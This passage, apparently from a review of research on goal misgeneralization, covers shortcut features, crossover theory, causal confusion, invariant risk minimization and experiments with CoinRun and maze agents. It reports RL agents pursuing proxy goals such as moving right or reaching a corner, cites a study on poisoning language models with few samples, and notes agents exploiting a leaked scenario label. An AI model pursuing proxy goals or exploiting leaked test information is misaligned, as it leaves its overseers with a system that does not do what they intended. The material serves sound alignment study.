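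Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two institutions. When the two had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The experiment shows that training can favor environment clues, but it doesn't show a crossover because it did not vary the amount of data. Pooling the hospitals didn't clearly harm performance elsewhere, since networks trained on one institution alone scored lower in Indiana, at 0.725 and 0.756. All the Indiana figures are imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there.

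In the compression theory, the learned rule may be robust only when the amount of training data, $N$, is between a lower and an upper limit. Below the lower limit, there is too little data to justify the intended rule over a simple proxy. Above the upper limit, there is enough to justify a rule that uses environment clues. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a robust rule. But if the environment clues are easy to learn, the range between the limits may be empty, and the learner can go straight from the simple proxy to the rule that uses the clues. If no other rule fits better than the intended one, there is no upper limit.

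Friedl and colleagues showed that an evaluator's predictable mistakes can make dishonesty optimal in training. These mistakes can also create an upper limit. The compression argument suggests that a simpler honest rule might survive until there is enough data to make the mistakes worth learning.

Both limits depend on what the learner starts with. Marty and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that pretraining on diverse data stores useful structure in a network's weights, so that complex rules take fewer extra bits to learn in later training. If pretraining cut the intended rule's extra length relative to the proxy from 2,000 bits to 200, the crossover for a proxy that fails in 1% of cases would fall from about 25,000 cases to about 2,500. Pretraining might also reduce the bits needed to learn environment clues, which would lower the upper limit. Against a perfectly correlated proxy, narrowing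 the gap would not be enough, because the intended rule would have to take fewer bits than the proxy.

### A test with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a version of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is an unreliable clue to their value. The task is to decide whether a digit is 5 or more. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In the first, images labelled "below 5" are green and the others are red, and in the second the colours are reversed. Some images also have a watermark down the right edge, a 32-pixel pattern taken from a bank specific to the image's environment.

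The researchers looked for the lower limit by putting three-quarters of the images in the first environment and leaving out the watermarks. Colour alone then gives the right answer 75% of the time, and the shape of the digit always does. They looked for the upper limit by splitting the images equally between the environments and flipping 15% of the labels. Colour alone is then useless, and shape is right 85% of the time. But a network that has memorized all 100 watermarks can identify the environment, and colour then determines the label, even when it has been flipped. By the crossover formula, this rule combining watermarks and colour needs about 0.61 fewer bits per image than the digit rule, so each extra 1,000 bits in its description would delay the switch by about 1,640 images.

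The prediction requires a description length for each rule, which nobody can calculate exactly for a trained network. The researchers estimated it by prequential coding, which uses the labels already sent to predict the next ones. They trained new networks on larger and larger samples in which only one feature was informative. If $p_i$ is the network trained on the labels before the $i$-th and $p_N$ is the final one, the estimate is

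$$L(p_N)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)+\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)\right].$$

This is the total extra loss on new labels before the network has finished learning. A rule counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

The researchers then trained networks on the full images at each sample size. To measure how much the networks relied on a feature, such as colour, they shuffled it among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed crossover is the sample size at which shuffling one feature begins to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other.

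Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more. In the second setting, they relied on shape most at intermediate sample sizes, then shifted to the watermarks at larger ones. Also as predicted, networks switched to shape sooner when colour was a poorer guide to the label, and kept relying on shape for longer when there were more watermarks to memorize. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.976.

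The predicted and observed sizes were also close to equal, which a high correlation alone would not show, because every prediction could be wrong by the same factor. The test is not fully independent, since the predictions rely on training the same kind of network on one feature at a time. It shows that how quickly networks learn each rule separately is a good guide to which one they use when several are available. This would be difficult to apply to a goal that nobody can isolate in its own training set.

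Marty and colleagues point out that their candidate rules use entirely separate features, some of them perfectly predictive. Real tasks have many partly predictive features that interact, so a learner may blend them. Even in this test, the networks shifted gradually where the theory predicts a sudden switch. The researchers used simple images and networks with only two hidden layers because each estimate requires training many networks from scratch. The formula requires the most data when failures are rare, but in the main test of the lower limit, colour failed in a quarter of the training images.

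### Whether ordinary training follows the formula

An older experiment with a language model supports the idea that harder rules need more evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write positive text if a prompt had a target feature and negative text otherwise. In one task, the target was a film rating above 6 out of 10, and the word "review" was a misleading feature that usually appeared with it. The researchers used description length to measure how easily the model could detect each feature. GPT-2 learned the easiest target without any counterexamples, which are prompts with the misleading feature but not the target. For three harder targets, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of training prompts before the model did well on such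 prompts.

These counterexamples did not always teach the model the target feature. Training never included prompts with only the target feature, and on most of the harder tasks the model did not learn to handle such prompts. In the hardest task, a high share of counterexamples led the model to write negative text even when both features were present. Counterexamples to one proxy can therefore still leave a model with another wrong rule.

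The crossover formula also assumes that training finds the rule with the smallest total cost. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers started with small networks that already solved a task perfectly, such as predicting strings with a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. Further training by gradient descent moved the networks away from the perfect solution and made them worse on test strings, with or without the standard penalties on large weights. When the objective included description length, the networks kept the perfect solution or found a shorter one that did nearly as well. But this objective has no usable gradient, so the researchers had to optimize it with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the best results. Ordinary training therefore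 doesn't always find the shortest description, and a large network may memorize the exceptions while keeping the proxy for everything else.

Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, leads to a similar crossover with a different measure of complexity. Its learning coefficient $\lambda$ is lower when a larger region of parameter settings performs nearly as well as the best one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use it to compare a simple misaligned solution with a complex aligned one. If the aligned solution has a lower loss by $\Delta\ell$ per case and a higher coefficient by $\Delta\lambda$, the misaligned one remains more probable as long as

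$$\frac{n}{\log n}<\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}.$$

The penalty for complexity grows with $\log n$ here instead of staying fixed, but the benefit of accuracy grows with $n$ and eventually outweighs it. For instance, if $\Delta\lambda$ is 100, a calibrated proxy that fails in 1% of cases loses its advantage at about 17,000 cases, and one that fails in 0.1% loses it at about 150,000. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) calls it a central open question whether this theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

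*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task where the label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input alone predicts it. The paper proves that a sample large enough for stochastic gradient descent to learn this rule is no longer large enough when a simpler feature also correlates with the label.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) derived the same kind of crossover for reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, and looked for signs of it in a grid world. An agent received a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In the main run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of levels and could be anywhere in the other 60%. The agent first moved up or left at random. It then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way, and only later learned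 to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks, the average estimate of the learning coefficient rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

If training had stopped during the second stage, the agent would have pursued the corner, even though most levels gave evidence against that goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who designed the original version of this environment, prove a related theorem about approximately optimal policies. Elliott and colleagues say that the precise relationship between their Bayesian theory and gradient descent remains unknown. The stages fit the theory, but they do not show that the sample size at which an agent changes its goal follows from the formula.

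### When the network has too little capacity

In the compression formula, enough data always makes the more accurate rule worthwhile, but a network of fixed size may lack the capacity to learn it, however many examples it gets. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) tested whether language models could recall facts from invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to rise when the share exceeded 30%.

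Gu and colleagues explain this as a competition for capacity. A small model lowers its overall loss most by using its parameters on the web text, so it uses almost none on the biographies until they are common enough or the model is large enough. In their experiments, when the number of parameters doubled, a fact had to appear a little less than half as often for a model to learn it. They found similar thresholds when models had to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect is not limited to isolated facts.

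Other exceptions are much easier to learn. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that whether models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned an exceptional behaviour depended on the absolute number of training examples showing it, not their share of the data. The crossover formula gives a similar pattern. In the worked example, the share of distinguishing cases falls a hundredfold from the first row to the third, but the number needed falls by less than half. This result probably differs from Gu and colleagues' because one repeated behaviour takes little capacity to learn, while hundreds of thousands of biographies take a great deal.

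A rule for recognizing recycling bins should be closer to the single behaviour, because a network that learns it once can use it in every room with a green bin. If a small network has no capacity left for that rule, adding parameters could help it replace the proxy, as long as the training data include rooms where the proxy fails.

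## Theory: hidden causes and mixtures of environments

More data can eventually steer a network away from an imperfect proxy if its inputs show what distinguishes the exceptions, such as the green color of a recycling bin. If the data omit the distinguishing feature, the exceptions look like noise, and the network can keep relying on an unreliable correlation however many exceptions it is trained on. This argument applies even to diverse data, and it challenges the scaling hypothesis, the view that very large networks trained with a simple loss on very large fixed datasets will become generally capable.

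### A correlation that depends on the mix

Suppose a network predicts from people's clothes whether they will buy ice cream. The weather affects both, but the data do not record it. People in shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of other days. If $s$ is the share of sunny days among the days on which people wear shorts, the best prediction for someone in shorts is

$$P(\text{ice cream}\mid\text{shorts})=0.90\,s+0.25\,(1-s).$$

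If 80% of shorts-wearing days are sunny, the prediction is 77%. If 20% are, it is 38%.

The correct weight is the share of shorts-wearing days that are sunny, which is easy to confuse with the share of all days that are sunny. If half of all days are sunny, and people wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of the others, then 80% of shorts-wearing days are sunny. That weight gives the correct answer of 77%, whereas the overall share of 50% would give 57.5%.

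A model might be trained on pooled records from two cities, one where 80% of shorts-wearing days are sunny and one where 20% are, with equal numbers of such days from each. Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average loss over all the examples together. If the model sees only the clothes, it learns to predict a 50% chance of sun, which is 30 points too low for the first city and 30 too high for the second. More records from the same cities only make the 50% estimate more precise. Records from other cities would change the estimate, but it would be right for a particular place only if shorts-wearing days there were as likely to be sunny as those in the pooled data. Even including that place in the training data is not enough, because the other cities' records still affect the average.

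*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) makes a similar point about classifying coloured digits. Even if the training data cover every possible environment, what a network learns from ordinary training depends on how much of the data comes from each. If nearly all of it comes from environments where colour predicts the label better than shape does, the network will use colour.

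### Predicting and acting

A good prediction can be a poor guide to action. Assume that clothes have no effect on appetite, so that in any given weather people buy ice cream equally often whatever they wear. In the city where half of all days are sunny, people in shorts buy ice cream on 77% of days and everyone else on 38%. A shopkeeper who mistook this gap for an effect of shorts might give them away and expect sales to soar. Causal theory writes $do(\text{shorts})$ for making people wear shorts, as opposed to observing that they do. The result would be

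$$P(\text{ice cream}\mid do(\text{shorts}))=0.90\times0.5+0.25\times0.5=57.5\%,$$

which is exactly the rate before the giveaway. The overall share of sunny days is the right weight here, because people now wear shorts whatever the weather.

The giveaway also removes the correlation it was based on, since people in shorts now buy ice cream on 57.5% of days instead of 77%. A model that learns from records and then makes decisions can therefore cause its own distribution shift.

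The term "causal confusion" comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which studies networks that learn to copy an expert's actions. In the paper's thought experiment, two networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One network's input also includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both reach a low training loss, but the network with the dashboard learns to brake only when the light is on. The light predicts braking well in the recordings because a driver who has started braking usually continues. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it never starts braking. The real cause of braking, a pedestrian in the road, is visible in the recordings, so causal confusion does not require a hidden cause.

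De Haan and colleagues produced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input, for example as a small number in the corner of an Atari game. Without this addition, the networks' scores approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. With it, the networks needed many more demonstrations to come close to the expert's scores, or never did. A lower loss on the training distribution can also come with worse behaviour. In Pong, the extra information lowered both the loss on held-out demonstrations and the score in play. The team found the same pattern in earlier results on simulated driving, where networks also given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better but had about twice as many collisions.

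The shopkeeper has the right goal and pursues it badly, which is a failure of capability. In goal misgeneralization, the confusion would affect the goal itself, as when a system trained to sell ice cream comes to pursue getting people into shorts instead. One objection is that causal confusion mainly limits what AI can do, so developers will fix it for their own reasons. That is plausible for mistakes that make a product useless. But many powerful abilities may not need a correct causal model, and a system can be good at pursuing the wrong goal, such as getting people into shorts.

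### Whether scale can supply the missing cause

Another objection is that a language model can learn about causes from its training text, which includes statements that correlation is not causation, that the moon causes the tides and that tiny organisms cause mould. People also learn most of their science from books rather than from their own experiments. Defenders of the argument accept that a model will learn to write about causes as people do, and that this takes some causal reasoning. But they doubt that it will reason this way reliably, or that the causal knowledge it can state will shape its other predictions.

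Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, support the objection. They trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert that changed each of five variables in turn, observed the effects, and then used the results to maximize one of the variables. Variable D never influenced variable E in the recordings but did in the test, where the agents discovered the link through their own experiments and earned close to the best possible reward. The agents had learned from fixed data how to investigate, but they needed to intervene during the test because observation alone was not enough.

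In another of their experiments, the proxies were perfectly correlated. The rewarded object was unique in its colour, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict a written explanation that mentioned only one feature. When the experimenters later gave each unique feature to a different object, agents trained on explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations settled which feature these agents used, which more rewarded choices would not have done. Lampinen and colleagues argue that text on the internet is not purely observational data, because it contains many accounts of experiments with explanations of the results. They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that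 had received no post-training. It could apply an experimental strategy to a feature that had never mattered in the examples in its prompt, but only if the prompt included explanations or reasoning.

In *CausalGame* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested whether much more capable models look for hidden causes unprompted. A model designs a drone, sends out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, then submits a final design, which the game tests on 1,000 more drones. In one set of scenarios, hidden electromagnetic interference determines both how high the drones fly and whether they fail, so altitude predicts survival without causing it. In others, the model sees only the drones that came back, which also creates misleading correlations.

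None of the 30 models tested came near the best possible results. The best designs would bring back 78–85% of drones, depending on the scenario. The top model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0%, while leaving the starting design unchanged gave 49.0%. Models also had to explain their designs, and only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. In the scenarios with hidden interference, only two runs came close to the best survival rate, and the model didn't identify the mechanism in either one. More computing power for reasoning made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its standard setting, 67.8% at a higher one and 65.4% at the highest, and these gaps are smaller than the variation in each model's results.

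This counts against the strong version of the objection, since models that have read a great deal about confounding usually failed to find it. It is weaker evidence about scale itself, because reasoning for longer is different from having more parameters or more training text, and Chen and colleagues did not vary either of those in a controlled way. They found that scores in the game correlated only weakly with scores on most general benchmarks, which suggests that models may not gain this skill as they improve in general. But a better software framework for running the agents raised survival by an average of 6.9 points across five models, so some of the shortfall came from how the models were run. The leading models of late 2026 are also newer than those tested.

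Another reply is that unreliable correlations are shallow patterns, so a model that compresses its data better and better should eventually replace them with the simpler causal structure underneath. Defenders of the argument call this possible but speculative. The shorts example shows that compression favours the causal rule only if the data contain the cause or enough traces of it. In the city where half the days are sunny, someone who ignores clothes must predict 57.5% for everyone, while someone who uses them can predict 77% or 38%. This saves about 0.12 bits per person per day, or some 116,000 bits over a million records. So as long as the data omit the weather, using shorts improves compression. If the data recorded the weather, clothes would save nothing more and a good compressor could drop them.

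A further reply is that deep networks can infer variables nobody recorded. Shorts, sunscreen and crowded parks tend to occur together, and a network could represent the sunshine that causes all three, much as Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors from his pea plants without seeing a gene. A model trained on fixed data can form such a hypothesis, but confirming it requires labels or interventions, just as Mendel needed to cross his plants to discover his factors.

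This answer is too strong about prediction. If other clues revealed the weather perfectly, using the weather would save a further 0.23 bits per record, so ordinary training would reward a network for working it out. But a network that predicts well could still be wrong about what would happen if someone changed the clothes, because different causal models can produce the same frequencies, as they did in Bellot and colleagues' medical example. The network might also learn to recognize the city instead of the weather. That would improve its predictions in the training cities, as clues to the hospital did in Zech and colleagues' X-ray study, but not in a new city.

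### Environment labels

Labelling each example with its environment keeps information that pooling discards. In the two-city example, a model that knows the city can predict 77% in one and 38% in the other. The labels also show that the correlation is unstable, and researchers hope to use this to separate reliable features from unreliable ones. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels, in which most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. A network can classify the animals by background. But if the share of cows on grass varies between sets of photographs, the background will be a better guide in some sets than in others, while the animal's shape should be equally useful in all of them. The method therefore looks for features on which the same classifier is the best choice in every environment.

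*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes a simpler penalty. If $\mathcal{R}_e(\theta)$ is the loss in environment $e$ of a network with parameters $\theta$, training minimizes

$$\sum_{e}\mathcal{R}_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big[\mathcal{R}_e(\theta)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_e$ measures how much the loss differs between environments, and a larger $\beta$ makes such differences more costly. In a test with coloured digits, colour gave the right answer 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Shape was right 75% of the time everywhere. Ordinary training scored 17.1% in the test environment, invariant risk minimization 66.9% and the new penalty 68.7%. However, some of these results depended on tuning with the test data. When researchers tuned the three methods using only data from the training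 environments, in a set of benchmarks called DomainBed, all three scored about 52% on coloured digits.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, report clearer gains from invariant risk minimization on text. In one of their set-ups, a hidden variable affected both a text's label and a word that the researchers inserted. The word followed the hidden variable 99% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but always did the opposite in the test. On news articles, ordinary training scored 24.4% in the test and invariant risk minimization scored 69.9%. Invariant risk minimization scored higher in all nine combinations of dataset and type of shortcut, by between 6.9 and 58.1 points, though it always lost some accuracy on data like the training data. It also helped with a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession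 in short biographies.

If two environments have the same correlation, the method does no better than ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a single layer on top of a small fixed language model, and they warn that a network with many more parameters may find ways to satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut. More capacity could therefore weaken this remedy. Equal losses are not a sure sign of the right rule either, since *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that even an invariant predictor can have different losses in different environments.

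Labels also don't reveal the hidden cause. City labels would show that shorts are an unreliable clue, but the model still couldn't learn from them how sunny it is in a city it has never seen. A label that describes the hidden conditions can help much more. Chen and colleagues found that some agents in an early version of CausalGame had read the hidden scenario's name in a data field that accidentally exposed it. Knowing the name raised survival in those trials by an average of 18.5 points, and the researchers removed it before collecting their main results.

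### Interventions

A shopkeeper who gave shorts to randomly chosen people would find that they bought no more ice cream than anyone else. The experiment works without weather records because chance alone determines who gets the shorts. By contrast, training the network further on ordinary records from a new city would only move its prediction towards the local figure, replacing one unreliable correlation with another.

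*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves that interventions can identify causes in a simple case. If every relationship is linear and the data include three different interventions on each input, only the rule that uses the true causes has the same loss under every intervention. The theorem assumes that the inputs include every cause of the outcome, so it would not cover the case where the weather is missing.

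De Haan and colleagues turned the idea into a method for imitation learning. An expert's action might depend on any subset of the inputs, so they trained one network to act on whichever subset it is given. To find the right subset, they either tried different ones and compared the rewards, or deliberately chose distinguishing cases by asking the expert what to do in situations where the resulting policies disagreed most. On their tasks, asking the expert in this way took far fewer questions than a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert to label the situations a learner gets into. The method still requires an expert who can answer or an environment in which mistakes are tolerable, and it would be unacceptable to put a human driver in danger to see when they brake.

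### Separate criteria

Averaging can also hide a failure that the data do contain. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) considers a car that learns by predicting what human drivers do. Suppose model A predicts ordinary driving slightly better than model B, with a loss 0.001 bits lower per scene, but gives only a 50% probability to steering around a rare hazard, where B is almost certain. A's loss is then about one bit higher than B's on each hazard. If hazards occur in one scene in 10,000, this adds only 0.0001 bits to A's average loss, so A still has the lower average even though it is far more dangerous.

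They propose replacing the single average with many criteria. Each has its own loss function $\ell$, its own distribution of cases $\mathcal{D}$ and a threshold $\tau$ for acceptable loss. The aim is to find a model $h$ that minimizes

$$P_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\ell(h,x)>\tau\Big],$$

the probability that it fails a criterion drawn at random. Once the car predicts ordinary driving well enough, doing so even better earns nothing and cannot make up for hitting obstacles. The hazard criterion can also carry as much weight as the designers like, however rare hazards are on the road. A training method in the paper repeatedly shifts weight towards criteria that the model still fails. It provably meets all the training criteria if some model can meet them with room to spare and the underlying optimizer is good enough.

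Designers can also hold back some criteria for testing, as they already do with examples. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and a finished model exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of all criteria. By one of the paper's theorems, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing a test on 120 fresh criteria with 35 examples each. Such a test could reveal a proxy that none of the training criteria had revealed.

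The guarantee covers only the population the designers draw their criteria from. If every criterion for the office robot involves blue recycling bins, a robot that follows the blue-bin rule meets them all. Separate criteria also cannot make up for missing inputs. A shop could require accurate predictions on both sunny and cloudy days, but a model whose only input is shorts has to give the same prediction on both, and no single prediction is close to both 90% and 25%. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training criteria a model must meet before it can be expected to meet new ones.

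## Experiments with agents in mazes and games

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. A program generates the levels, so training data is practically unlimited, and agents trained on enough levels learned to play nearly perfectly. But because the coin is always at the far right, "move right" is a perfectly correlated proxy for "get the coin", and both goals lead to the same behaviour in every level.

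Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, rewarding them only for reaching the coin, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They often collected it anyway because it was in their way. In a repeat of the experiment for *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

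Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a pool of almost 100 million training levels, about a thousand times as many, and their agents also learned to run to the end. The agents earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they were probably just bumping into it. Shah and colleagues also used a different network and learning algorithm, so this isn't a controlled test of the number of levels. But we would expect this result if extra levels of the same kind provide no evidence against the proxy.

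A small change to the levels themselves had a much larger effect. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, agents became far more likely to pursue it, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin anywhere in the last fifth, and these agents found it wherever it was.

### Which proxy an agent learns

An agent that runs past the coin could be trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, which supports "move right".

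The agent's network had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of the coin did not significantly change them. So a single training run had produced two different proxies, "move right" in the part that chooses actions and "be at the wall" in the critic.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The training reward was consistent with pursuing either the shape or the colour, so neither choice was obviously correct. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, so something about the network or the learning method must have favoured colour.

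The agents also kept following some proxies after training included cases where those proxies failed. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, an agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in increasingly large regions around the corner. To their surprise, the agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Their CoinRun experiment did not test any share of randomized levels between zero and 2%, so it does not show how rare cases that distinguish the goal from the proxy can be before an agent stops learning from them.

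### Why a rare failure can survive training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues answer part of this question with a theorem, in which the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible reward under the intended goal. In all other levels, called non-distinguishing, every policy that is best for the proxy also earns the best possible reward under the intended goal. The share of distinguishing levels is $a$ in training and $b$ in use.

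Real training rarely finds the best policy, so Theorem 1 assumes only that it finds one whose average reward is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. By the theorem, if $a\le\varepsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in use and falls more than $bC$ short of the best possible reward there.

The proof constructs such a policy, $\tilde\pi$, which pursues the proxy in every level and does so in a costly way wherever the two goals conflict. Compared with a policy $\pi^*$ that is always best for the intended goal, it loses nothing in a share $1-a$ of training levels. In the rest it can lose at most 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore

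$$V^R(\pi^*;\text{training})-V^R(\tilde\pi;\text{training})\le(1-a)\times0+a\times1=a\le\varepsilon.$$

In use, the policy loses more than $C$ in a share $b$ of levels, so its average loss is above $bC$. For example, suppose distinguishing levels make up 0.5% of training and all of use, the tolerance is 1%, and $C$ is 0.8. The policy then loses at most 0.005 in training, which is within the tolerance, and more than 0.8 in use.

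Drawing more levels from the same distribution does not change $a$, but training for longer or with a larger network may reduce $\varepsilon$. If $a$ is above zero and $\varepsilon$ falls to $aC$ or below, a policy that loses more than $C$ in every distinguishing level no longer counts as near-optimal. If $a$ is zero, $a\le\varepsilon$ holds even with perfect training, so further optimization cannot rule out the proxy.

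The theorem shows only that training may find a bad policy. It does not account for the inductive biases that determine which near-optimal policy training finds, so measuring the risk requires experiments.

### How many distinguishing levels agents needed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds based on the games of Langosco and colleagues. In each one, a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 maze with randomly placed walls. In the third, the mouse uses up one key for each chest it opens, and only chests earn a reward. Gathering every key is usually worthwhile when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests.

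| World | Intended goal | Proxy | Ordinary training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
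| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. Their ordinary training method was domain randomization, which keeps drawing new levels from a fixed distribution. They trained each agent for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and then tested it on distinguishing levels.

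At shares below those in the last column, agents did worse on distinguishing levels because they pursued the proxy. They reliably reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, and they still did well on ordinary levels. This was therefore goal misgeneralization rather than a general loss of ability.

These thresholds correspond to large numbers of mazes. With the paper's settings, 200 million steps cover about 1.6 million mazes. When 1% of the mazes came from the generator that places the cheese anywhere, the agent in Cheese in the Corner trained on roughly 16,000 of them and still learned to go to the corner. By comparison, in the worked example of the crossover formula, a proxy that fails in 1% of cases loses its advantage after only about 250 failures.

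The example's figures are assumptions, so the gap doesn't refute the formula, but agents may need more exceptions than classifiers. A classifier receives the right label in every training case. An agent that goes to the corner and stays there receives no reward and no signal that it should have gone to the cheese, so it learns from the exception only if it happens to find the cheese. This may also help explain why 2% was enough in CoinRun, where agents often run into the coin by accident.

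The threshold also depends on how the agent receives its input. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately made the dish more prominent by marking its position in six layers of the input grid and the cheese's position in only one. When the dish also had one layer, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding layers for the dish made training much more likely to produce an agent that pursued the dish, although the mazes and rewards were the same.

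A designer therefore can't tell from the training data alone what share of distinguishing cases would be safe. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict how an agent will behave in new environments from how it was trained. The study trained agents in more than 100 different ways and tested each in over 250 new environments.

### What longer training changed

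Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps to test whether more training would remove the proxy. The program generates new mazes throughout training, so the agents also trained on seven and a half times as many mazes from the same distribution.

When 0.1% of the mazes were distinguishing, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. This is evidence that more data from the same distribution can stop agents from pursuing a proxy that is imperfectly correlated with the intended goal. It fits Theorem 1 if longer training reduces the tolerance.

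At lower shares, further training helped less and less. Most of the paper's alternative methods, which choose training levels more selectively, achieved better results within 200 million steps than these agents did after 1.5 billion. The researchers did only three training runs per setting and tested this in only one world, the one where ordinary training had already done best.

### Training on high-regret levels

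The alternative methods look for levels where the agent is doing much worse than it could. Regret measures this shortfall. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, it is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta),$$

the best possible reward minus the reward that the policy can expect. If the mouse goes to an empty corner while the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is high. If the cheese is in the corner, its regret is low.

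Minimax expected regret is a training objective that favors the policy with the lowest worst-case average regret. For each policy, an imaginary adversary chooses the mixture of levels that makes average regret highest. A mouse that always goes to the corner does badly by this standard because the adversary can choose levels where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare those levels are in the original training distribution.

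Theorem 2 is that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in use. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so one policy can be best in every level and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels the adversary could choose, including the one it will meet in use.

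This guarantee is much stronger than any that ordinary training offers, but it requires stronger assumptions. The adversary must be able to produce the situations that occur in use, and the reward must be correct in them. For the office robot, the simulator would have to generate green recycling bins, and the reward would have to be correct when they appear. The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't observe everything that distinguishes one level from another.

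Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried having the adversary choose levels where the agent earns little reward, but it filled its collection with impossible mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the stored levels for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels that the program generated. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in a maze that nobody can solve.

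### Where regret-based training worked and failed

The researchers tested two practical versions of the adversary. Prioritized level replay stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL, a more advanced method, also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could produce varied copies of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

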